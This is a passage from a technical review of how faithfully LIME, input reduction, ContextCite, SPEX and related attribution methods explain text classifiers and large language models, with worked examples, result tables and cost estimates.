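The largest percentage gains come from the two datasets on which LIME did worse than chance. On ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM scores 135% higher than LIME but only 0.098 above chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would give a much higher score. LIME's score of 0.255 there means that it systematically ranked the marked words low. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to broken copies that provide no signal, but a method with no signal would score about 0.5, so the low score needs another explanation.

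The settings may be part of the reason. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but the released program's default for text is 25. If they ran that program at 0.75, a copy missing a tenth of its words would have had a weight of less than a billionth, and the surrogate would have learned almost nothing from most copies.

The test also used only 150 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Mihaila and colleagues write that they collected human annotations for the film reviews and the ungrammatical sentences, but in their appendix they describe two people checking words that an earlier version of Claude had marked. The method and the standard for judging it may therefore share biases. Twenty copies are also very few, because a text with 20 or more distinct words has more unknown weights than copies, so many different sets of weights fit the outputs equally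 well.

Short texts require a moderate amount of computation. LIME-LLM needed one request to the language model per text and took 58 minutes for all 150 texts, or about 23 seconds each. LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours, and produced no valid explanation for 86% of the toxic posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

### Whether a rewrite isolates one word

LIME-LLM changes only the removed words, but filling a gap still makes two changes, because one word disappears and another appears. Consider two simple models for the review "funny moving film". NEEDS-FUNNY outputs 1 only if the text contains "funny". NO-DULL outputs 1 unless the text contains "dull".

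| Change to "funny" | New text | NEEDS-FUNNY | NO-DULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | moving film | 0 | 1 |
| Rewritten to keep the label | charming moving film | 0 | 1 |
| Rewritten to change the label | dull moving film | 0 | 0 |

Deleting "funny" shows that NO-DULL does not use the word. The third row seems to show the opposite, but the output falls there because "dull" was added, not because "funny" was removed. A surrogate that records only whether "funny" is present has no weight for "dull", so it attributes the drop to the loss of "funny". Rewrites that keep the label reduce this error, but they don't eliminate it in LIME-LLM, where half the copies are meant to change the label.

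The choice of words to remove makes the problem worse. To produce a text with a different label, LIME-LLM preferentially removes words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and does not allow the language model to replace them with synonyms. The words that people would mark as important are therefore the most likely to be replaced by their opposites, and their weights rise if the classifier responds to those opposites. This helps a method match human annotations whether or not the classifier used the original words.

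Rewrites also bring back correlations that random deletion removes. If "moving" stays in a review, a language model that fills the gaps naturally will tend to use words that go with it. The weight of "moving" then includes part of the effect of those words.

Fluent rewrites are better suited to claims about whole edits, including edits that add new words, as in Hase and Bansal's altered review. A language model can propose the edit, and a single query to the model being explained is enough to check that "dull moving film" gets a different label from "funny moving film". An explanation based on this result is accurate however the sentence was produced, as long as it names both words and does not attribute the whole effect to "funny".

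## Tests of faithfulness and their results

Explanation methods can contradict each other about a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four of them to BERT's prediction about a sentence from a film review. One gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to names can't tell from these scores whether it does. To find out which method is right, researchers need cases where they already know what the model relied on.

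### Readable classifiers

In the 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested its faithfulness on logistic regression models and decision trees that used no more than ten words for any prediction. They trained the models on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, then measured recall, the share of the words used in a prediction that appeared in a ten-word explanation. With 15,000 copies per text, LIME had an average recall of over 90% for both types of model on both sets of reviews.

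Recall does not count irrelevant words against a list. If a decision tree uses four words of a review, a ten-word list can contain those four plus six that the tree does not use, and still score 100%. The result shows that LIME rarely misses a word when only a few words matter, but not that every word on its list matters. The test also used three times as many altered copies of each review as the released program makes by default.

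One method compared with LIME in this test greedily deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. It did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often has no effect on a tree's output. The same happens with model EITHER, which outputs 1 if a review contains "funny" or "moving", when a review contains both words.

Input reduction, which deletes the least important words, would have a different problem with this test. For EITHER, it returns just one of the two words the model can use, "funny" or "moving", so its recall would be 50% even though that word is enough for the prediction.

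Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models too complex for a person to interpret, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees. They labelled a random quarter of all words untrustworthy and checked whether removing those words from a review changed the model's prediction. A simulated user tried to predict the result from the explanation alone, by removing the untrustworthy words from LIME's weighted sum. For every model, LIME led to better judgements than the other explanation methods, which suggests that its weights estimate the effect of deleting many words at once fairly well.

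However, the design of the comparison favoured LIME. The greedy method and a random choice of words produce lists without weights, so the simulated user rejected a prediction if its list contained any untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words has only about a 6% chance of containing no untrustworthy words.

### A network that discards most of the text

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, tested LIME on a neural network whose behaviour they partly knew. One part of the network selects words from a beer review, and the other predicts a rating between 0 and 1 from those words alone. They trained a separate network for each of appearance, aroma and palate.

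A word that the network doesn't select can still affect the rating by changing which other words it selects. For example, the network could select only "very" from "very good" and only "not" from "not good". The second part could then learn to give "very" a rating of 1 and "not" a rating of 0.1, although "good" never reaches it. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues ran the network again on only the selected words and kept a review only if the network selected all of them again. In the example, "very" alone would fail this check. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, a selected word whose removal changed the rating by 0.1 or more.

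Between 12% and 23% of the reviews passed both checks, depending on the aspect. On these reviews, an explanation method made an error if it ranked an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The table compares LIME with SHAP and with L2X, which trains a separate network to pick a fixed number of words.

| Method | Reviews with an unselected word in first place (appearance, aroma, palate) | Reviews with at least one error (appearance, aroma, palate) |
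|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2%, 14.8%, 2.9% | 24.4%, 32.1%, 13.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7%, 4.2%, 2.7% | 16.8%, 13.5%, 9.2% |
| L2X | 6.6%, 13.0%, 12.8% | 28.9%, 31.6%, 29.8% |

LIME's errors were usually large. In the appearance reviews with errors, it ranked on average about 29 unselected words above a clearly relevant word, compared with about 7 for SHAP. In one palate review, both methods ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, although the network had selected neither word. Most people would accept "mouthfeel" as a reason for a palate rating.

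Some of these errors may be accurate descriptions of how a model treats similar texts, though not of the single prediction being explained. Camburu and colleagues describe a program that, in simplified form, returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither. For a review with both words, the program returns 0.7 because of "nice", and "good" has no effect. A method that averages over all possible deletions still gives "good" 0.3 and "nice" 0.4, because "good" determines the result whenever "nice" is missing.

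The beer networks may do the same and select a new word when a selected one is missing. But SHAP also averages over deletions, and it made fewer errors than LIME on all three aspects, so the difference between the two questions can't explain all of LIME's errors.

### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues created known evidence by planting it in the training data. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in a dataset, inserted them at random positions in copies of ordinary texts, and labelled those copies according to a rule about the tokens. They tested three rules:

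- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present, so two tokens are needed, as in model BOTH.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

Networks learn similar shortcuts from real data. Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers trained on long film reviews largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Because the "3" means little without the words after it, Bastings and colleagues also tested rules with two tokens.

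They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on three datasets: short sentences from film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The networks correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens. Networks trained without the planted tokens got 50% right, so the other words in these texts did not help to classify them.

The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. Only the top token counts for the single-token rule, and the top two count for the other rules. The figures are averages over the three datasets, with good settings for each method.

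| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

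LIME almost always found the token when the rule involved one, but it missed about a quarter of the tokens when the rule involved two. Other methods did better on one network, but each did much worse on the other. Only LIME worked about equally well on both, which is useful to someone who doesn't know what kind of network they are querying.

The way LIME makes its copies may explain part of the drop for two tokens. In a long text, about two-thirds of the copies lack at least one of any two given words, and these copies carry about 46% of the total weight at the default bandwidth. When a planted token is missing, the planted rule no longer applies, so the network classifies the copy by its ordinary words. The surrogate then gives those words some weight, which correctly describes how the network treats the copies but moves a planted token down the list.

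LIME gave better results on average when it replaced words with the token for unknown words instead of deleting them. For ordered pairs in long film reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. All these results come from a single run with one trained network per setting.

The last row of the table shows gradient times embedding, the score Feng and colleagues used in input reduction to decide which word to delete. On BERT, it ranked a planted token first less than half the time. This may harm input reduction less than the figure suggests, because the method only has to avoid ranking a planted token last, and it recalculates the scores after every deletion.

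### From planted words to ordinary predictions

A method that finds planted words may not do as well on ordinary predictions, because a planted token or pair determines the label on its own. The evidence in an ordinary review may be spread over dozens of weakly predictive words, and sampling noise can easily change how LIME ranks them.

Ordinary evidence also comes in combinations of words, and LIME's precision on BERT fell from 0.99 to 0.75 when the test involved two tokens instead of one. Bastings and colleagues warn against judging a method by single-token tests alone. They also knew whether to look for one token or two, whereas someone reading a LIME explanation of a real prediction doesn't know how many of the top-ranked words are relevant.

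The beer reviews are unrepresentative in a similar way. Camburu and colleagues kept only reviews with at least one word that noticeably changed the rating on its own, and most of these had just one or two such words. This excluded reviews in which many words each contributed a little.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because there is little reason to trust a method to find weaker evidence if it misses the one word that determines a label.

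Neither study tested input reduction. A planted-word test of it would have to account for its stopping rule, which lets it keep deleting words as long as the prediction stays the same. Suppose the last two words left are a planted pair that makes the network predict "positive". If input reduction deletes one, a network with two labels still has to choose "positive" or "negative" for the other. It may happen to choose "positive", and then the result contains only one of the two words the network relied on.

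### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For most models, nobody knows which words are relevant, so researchers delete words and measure the effect. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, made two such scores standard. If an explanation names a set of words S,

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without S)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | x_S)

where y is the predicted label and x_S is the text with only the words in S. High comprehensiveness is good, because deleting the named words should lower the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is good, because keeping only those words should preserve it. Since an explanation that names more words usually does better, researchers fix the number of words or average over several lengths.

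The table applies both scores to the review "funny moving film".

| Words named | EITHER: comprehensiveness | EITHER: sufficiency | BOTH: comprehensiveness | BOTH: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| funny, moving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For EITHER, deleting "funny" doesn't change the output because "moving" is still there, so "funny" gets the same comprehensiveness score as the irrelevant word "film". Deleting both evaluative words reduces the output to its minimum. Keeping only "funny" preserves the full output, which gives it a perfect sufficiency score. For BOTH, "funny" alone gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score.

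The two scores therefore have to be read together, and even then they describe only the model's outputs. The program FUNNY-FIRST, which stops searching as soon as it finds "funny", has the same outputs as EITHER. An explanation that correctly named "funny" as the only word the program found would get a comprehensiveness of 0.

These scores can also be misleading when the model's answer is still correct after the important words are deleted. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) found that comprehensiveness was generally lower for "neutral" sentence pairs, which neither support nor contradict each other, than for contradictions. A neutral pair often stays neutral after its most important words are deleted, so even a faithful explanation can get a low score.

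### Judging deletion by deletion

Testing input reduction with sufficiency is somewhat circular, because the procedure searches for words that keep the model confident in its prediction. A good score is therefore almost guaranteed. When Feng and colleagues reduced the question about Tesla to "did", the model's confidence rose by 0.13. This gives "did" a sufficiency of −0.13, which makes it look better than the complete question.

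This problem affects LIME less directly, since LIME doesn't choose words by either score. But it learns its weights from copies of the text with words removed, and the test also uses such copies. If the model reacts strangely to missing words, this can affect the weights and the test results in the same way. The test may then support LIME's weights even if the model uses the words differently in the complete text.

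Hase and colleagues discuss a related objection by De Cao and colleagues, who considered a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small subset of the input that is enough to produce the same answer would return a single 8. De Cao and colleagues rejected this explanation because they had evidence that their model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked correctly but had the wrong goal. Anyone who wants to know which digits the model used should define "used" precisely and search for digits that meet that definition.

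The reply treats search methods fairly, but it doesn't solve the harder problem. If "used" refers to steps inside the model, a definition based on outputs cannot capture it, as the two programs for EITHER show.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a deletion test with retraining, which removes the highest-ranked words from the training and test texts, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from texts with words missing, a fall in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar input.

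But the new model may learn to use other evidence. Suppose every positive review in a dataset contains both "funny" and "moving", and the original model uses only "funny". If an explanation method correctly ranked "funny" first, the researchers would remove that word everywhere. The new model would then learn to use "moving" and be just as accurate, so it would wrongly appear that "funny" had not mattered.

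Hase and colleagues point out that this kind of test can be used to assess only large collections of explanations, not individual ones. EVAL-X scores individual explanations with a separate model trained on reduced texts, but that model may not respond to words as the original does. Hase and colleagues prefer to train the original model on reduced texts from the start, so that the same model is both tested and explained.

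### Comparing methods at equal cost

Hase and colleagues used both scores to compare LIME with other methods on six datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models in the usual way and ten more on both complete and reduced texts, and explained predictions on 500 test texts. Each method could run a model about 1,000 times per explanation. They scored explanations that selected 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results.

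Two of the competing methods search directly for the set of words with the best score. Random search tries random sets of the right size and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search, which the researchers designed, starts from ten random sets. It repeatedly swaps a selected word for an unselected one, keeps the change if the score improves, and never tries the same set twice.

The table shows the results in percentage points for the models trained on reduced texts.

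| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Sufficiency: local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search | Comprehensiveness: local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
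| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search, although the two nearly tied on the short film reviews. LIME did better than the gradient methods. Compared with random search, it had worse sufficiency on five of the six datasets but better comprehensiveness on four. On MultiRC, LIME also had slightly better comprehensiveness than Parallel Local Search.

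Losing to random search does not mean that LIME's words were worse than random words. Random search tries up to 1,000 sets of words and keeps the one that does best on the score used to judge it, while LIME produces one ranking without ever calculating that score. This advantage is large on short texts. A 24-word SNLI example has only 276 possible pairs of words, so 1,000 random attempts will cover nearly all of them.

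The search methods also had more runs in total, because they got 1,000 for each of the four lengths, while LIME used one ranking for all four. When Hase and colleagues divided 1,000 runs among the four lengths, LIME won 8 of 24 comparisons and search methods won 15. They suggest LIME when few runs are available and the user wants high comprehensiveness at several lengths.

For the short film reviews, trying every set of words identified the best possible explanations. These scored 49.3 on comprehensiveness and LIME's scored 45.8, so by this measure LIME had found most of the words that mattered.

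How the model was trained mattered as much as which method was used. On BoolQ, random search had a comprehensiveness score of 55.8 for ordinary models but 31.6 for those trained on reduced texts. Ordinary models reacted more strongly to missing words, which made it easier to find deletions that lowered their confidence. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to missing words as well as the quality of the explanation.

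Very low sufficiency scores can also mislead. On Evidence Inference, the models' confidence was about 20 points higher on the words that local search kept than on the full text. Those words exclude the ones that counted against the prediction, so they hide how close the decision was.

### LIME on newer classifiers

Heyen and colleagues measured LIME's comprehensiveness on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, ranging from 22 to 304 million parameters. They used LIME to explain 100 examples from each of three datasets and compared its top words with words that people had highlighted.

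| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, smallest → largest model | Overlap with people's highlights, smallest → largest model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 0.79 → 0.82 | no highlights available |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.73 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.26 |
| CoS-e (common-sense questions) | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.23 → 0.23 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, but only the increase on CoS-e is clearly larger than the margin of error. Even that increase doesn't establish that LIME's explanations became more faithful. A model that starts out more confident can lose more confidence when words are removed, and the scores weren't compared with those from random deletions.

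The largest model was also more accurate, but the words LIME picked out for it matched the words people highlighted no better. Heyen and colleagues see this as a sign that the explanations don't match what the models do internally. That follows only if more accurate models use the words that people would use, which the study didn't test.

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) did include random deletions in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They trained ModernBERT, a recent update of BERT, on 467 hospital discharge summaries from kidney stone patients to predict whether a patient's stay had been longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's top ten tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the effect with that of deleting random tokens.

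Deleting the first one or two of LIME's tokens usually made the model's confidence fall sharply, while deleting random tokens lowered it gradually. This is evidence that LIME's top tokens mattered to the model, though it comes from only 20 cases. After three or four deletions, removing more of LIME's tokens barely changed the confidence. Miok and colleagues conclude that the remaining tokens had little influence and that long lists of tokens encourage overinterpretation.

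Each token is tested only after the ones above it are gone, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the later tokens have no effect. For model BOTH, deleting "funny" lowers the output from 1 to 0, and then deleting "moving" changes nothing. The curve is flat from the second word onwards, although the two words are equally important. Testing each of LIME's ten tokens separately as well would have shown whether the later ones had an effect.

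Many of the tokens that LIME listed most often were underscores, numbers and words such as "and" and "Your". Miok and colleagues treat these as a weakness of the explanations. They may be right, but a model trained on a few hundred summaries could also have learned to rely on formatting, as the newsgroups classifier relied on "Host". Filtering out such tokens left words like "pain" and "ureteral", which made the explanations more plausible but didn't show that they were more faithful.

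A final demonstration used 500 copies of an invented patient note, each with random words masked. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that had lost most of its grammar. However, the note described chest pain, and the model had been trained only on patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unlike its training data.

### Random words as a baseline

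A raw score for comprehensiveness or sufficiency is hard to interpret, because deleting any words may lower a model's confidence. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random sets containing the same number of tokens. They first calculate how much of the prediction remains when the model keeps only the chosen tokens:

retained share = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

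Here s is the model's score for its prediction when it is given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

In one example, the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" gets a score of 0.78, and an empty text gets 0.50. If the model is given only "gorgeous seductive", the score is 0.72, so the retained share of the difference between those two scores is 0.79. If tokens from other texts fill the gaps, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and the retained share is 0.39. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the explanation is the same.

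In their main experiments, Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks. They did not include LIME, but their results show how much such tests depend on the method of removing words. For Llama 3.2 on pairs of sentences, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when the other tokens were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, the win rate was lower with deletion (71.3%) than with replacement (91.8%). In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement moved an attention explanation across the 55% minimum that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

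With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. In some of the worst examples, gradient scores ranked function words such as "a" above "gorgeous" and "witty". But nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, which is close to chance rather than clearly worse. A raw score would not have shown that any of the 18 did no better than chance.

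On sentence pairs for which people had marked the relevant words, agreement with those marks had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models tested). The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but the results make a strong one very unlikely. This is a reason to distrust studies that use human highlights to judge faithfulness.

In an appendix, Basu and Chakraborty also tested LIME on BERT with five datasets. Of four methods, LIME retained the largest share of the prediction on short film reviews (0.62) and sentence pairs (0.45). On long film reviews it retained only 0.18, compared with 0.52 for gradient scores, and it came last on both question-answering datasets. LIME was significantly better than random tokens for 11.4% of the short film reviews and for none of the texts in the other four datasets.

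The scores of 0% are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With 100 random sets per text, the p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce a result, cannot fall below about 0.01. The researchers also corrected for testing many texts at once. With 500 texts, this correction means that no result can count as significant unless at least 50 texts have very low p-values, so LIME could have beaten every random set on 49 long reviews and still scored 0%. The ranking of the four methods is more informative, and it suggests that LIME's advantage on short texts disappears on long ones.

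## LIME and input reduction on large language models

LIME and input reduction both need a number that can change as words are removed. For a classifier, this is the probability of the predicted label, but a large language model that answers a question or summarises an article returns text. Its prompts can also be much longer than a film review, and every altered copy requires another run of the model. Researchers have therefore changed what LIME measures, what it deletes and how many copies it makes.

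### Turning an answer into a number

The usual choice is the probability of the original answer. The investigator saves the model's answer to the full prompt, deletes part of the prompt and computes how probable the same answer is now. A language model produces text one token at a time, so this probability is a product with one factor per token. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average logarithm of these factors:

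S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Here x is the altered prompt and y_1 to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. The program feeds the model the original answer, rather than having it generate a new one, and reads off the probability of each token, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also does. If the answer is a single token such as "positive", S is the log-probability of that label.

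Some companies let users see only a model's text. The investigator then has the model answer each altered prompt and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. The two approaches can disagree about which part of the prompt matters most. In this invented example, the original answer is "The tower opened in 1889", with a probability of 0.90.

| Deleted from the prompt | New answer | Probability of the original answer | Fall in its log-probability |
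|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | The tower opened in 1889. | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence B | It opened in 1889. | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| Sentence C | The tower opened in 1887. | 0.18 | 1.61 |

B is the most important sentence by log-probability, although deleting it changes only the wording of the answer. Someone who cares about the year would choose C. A measure based on the similarity of the answers gives A an importance score of zero, because deleting it leaves the answer identical, and may give C a low score, because deleting it changes only one digit.

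Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several such measures on real models and found that the ranking of a prompt's parts depended on the measure used. Log-probability gave rankings unlike those from the measures based on text alone. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its explanations did well whichever measure they used to judge them. Where it isn't, they suggest BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's internal representations of their words.

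In a user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 88 people who work with language models judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful than those based on log-probability. The researchers infer that access to text alone may sometimes be enough to produce good explanations. But the participants saw only an article, a summary and coloured highlights, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

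### The cost of one explanation

Suppose someone wants to explain one answer about a 2,500-token document (100 sentences of 20 words each, at 1.25 tokens per word). The table shows how many tokens the model reads, excluding the short question and answer. Input reduction uses exact scores and continues until one unit is left, which is the case that takes the most computation.

| Method | Runs, deleting sentences | Tokens, deleting sentences | Runs, deleting words | Tokens, deleting words |
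|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 0.25 million | 2,000 | 5 million |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 6.2 million | 5,000 | 6.2 million |
| Input reduction | 5,050 | 8.3 million | 2,001,000 | 3.3 billion |

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, LIME costs about $6 per answer. Input reduction costs about $8 when it removes sentences and over $3,000 when it removes words. If the model has to write a new answer each time, those answers cost extra.

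This is why most methods for long prompts delete whole sentences or passages. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. It also includes C-LIME, a cheaper version of LIME in which the number of copies depends on the number of units. With ten copies per unit, the document above needs 1,000 runs, or about $2.50. C-LIME deletes only a few units at a time, so its copies stay close to the original.

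On one summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared C-LIME with an implementation of standard LIME that used the same units and at least as many runs. Deleting the parts that C-LIME ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the summary more than deleting those that LIME ranked highest. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as C-LIME on this model, scoring 14.1 against 14.7. The score is the area under the curve of the drop in log-probability as up to 20% of the tokens are deleted. On a 20-billion-parameter summarisation model, the gap was wider, with leave-one-out scoring 18.4 and C-LIME 21.3.

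### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs much further. Their method explains which parts of a supplied text, the context, led a model to write a particular statement. It calls these parts sources, and they are usually sentences. For a context with d sources, it works as follows:

1. Make a random copy of the context, keeping each source with probability 1/2. A list v of ones and zeros records which sources remain.
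2. Run the model on the copy and compute f(v), the probability of the original statement.
3. Convert the probability to log-odds, g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))).
4. Repeat this for n copies, 32 in the cheapest version tested.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the sources to the log-odds, using Lasso.

The last step chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/2n) · Σ (g(v_i) − b − w · v_i)² + λ · Σ |w_j|

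with λ = 0.01. Each weight is the score of one source. The log-odds can take any value, unlike a probability, so a weighted sum fits them more naturally. A weight of 3 means that including the source multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite made 32 copies of the context with sentences removed. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but Lasso can if most of the true weights are close to zero. Most were close to zero here, because two sentences accounted for most of the response. Removing both had about the same effect as the two separate removals added together.

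In theory, the number of copies needed grows with k · log(d), where k is the number of sources that matter. Doubling the context from 100 to 200 sentences therefore requires only about 15% more copies if k stays the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it at least halved or doubled the probability of the statement, and they usually found only a few.

For the 100-sentence document, 32 copies contain about 40,000 tokens and cost 4 cents at the assumed price. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the cost at 32 times that of generating the response. The actual cost may be lower because the copies are on average half as long as the document and the model doesn't generate the response again. The same 32 runs can also be used to explain every other statement in the response.

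ContextCite works much like LIME but counts all copies equally, so its weights describe the model's behaviour across all possible deletions, not just near the full prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on three datasets and two models. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when its highest-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out. The sources it picked out were also more influential than those picked out by Kernel SHAP, which weights the copies differently. When the sources were single words, the scores predicted the effect of random deletions less well, perhaps because more words matter and they depend on each other more.

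In one test of ContextCite, researchers hid a string of characters in Wikipedia articles to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. ContextCite appeared to make a mistake on an article about Tupper Lake in New York, attributing the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. But the model refused even without the hidden string, so ContextCite had found the actual trigger. Across all the tests, it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each.

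A source can support a statement and still get a low score. If the model learned a fact in training, removing the sentence that states it may change nothing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds that the usual tests of these methods measure only how likely the original response is, not whether the model still gets the task right.

### Sources that repeat or need each other

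A single weight per source causes the same difficulty for ContextCite as it does for LIME. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability 0.9 if the context contains the necessary information and 0.1 if it doesn't. The log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2. If we ignore the small effect of the Lasso penalty, the weights are:

| Where the information is | Weight of each source |
|---|---|
| In one sentence | 4.4 |
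| In either of two sentences, as in EITHER | 2.2 |
| Split between two sentences, as in BOTH | 2.2 |
| In any one of five sentences | 0.3 |

ContextCite gives tiny weights to five news reports that all state the same fact, because removing one matters only if the other four are also missing. All five are missing from one copy in 32 on average. With 32 copies, there is a 36% chance that none of them lacks all five, and then the copies provide no evidence that any of the reports matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail in such cases and suggest testing the weights on a few copies that were not used in the fit.

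*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for combinations of words or sentences. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", a method with one weight per word gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together. SPEX can give the pair its own term.

The models EITHER and BOTH show what such a term adds. Let a be +1 if "funny" is present and −1 if it is missing, and let b do the same for "moving". The two models are then exactly

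EITHER = 3/4 + a/4 + b/4 − ab/4

BOTH = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4

The terms for the single words are identical in both cases, but the term for the pair is negative when either word is enough on its own and positive when both are needed.

A text with 100 words has 4,950 possible pairs and over 75 million possible groups of five. SPEX avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few groups matter. It chooses the altered copies of the text using a code that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages, so that the important groups can be identified from the model's outputs. Kang and colleagues report that this works for inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for combinations could handle only about 20. SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly altered copies up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score, including LIME.

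But SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units, or $25 for the document above. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the outputs and extracts the important groups from them. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a Lasso fit like ContextCite's, and the Lasso fit stopped improving as the number of copies grew. Running time fell less than the number of runs did, by a factor of roughly three to five.

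The trees can miss a combination of words that have no effect separately. For example, a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two words is present equals 1/2 − ab/2, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding word is present and −1 if it is absent. This formula has no terms for the single words, so splitting on either word alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. ProxySPEX also needed about 200 terms to describe a prediction well in two of the tests, which makes for a list that is hard to read. Butler and colleagues concede that combinations are harder to understand than single scores.

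Kang and colleagues also found that the groups SPEX identified matched the sentences people marked as necessary for answering questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations, and that researchers have tested the method on only a handful of datasets. Agreement with people's choices would in any case be evidence only of plausibility.

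### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

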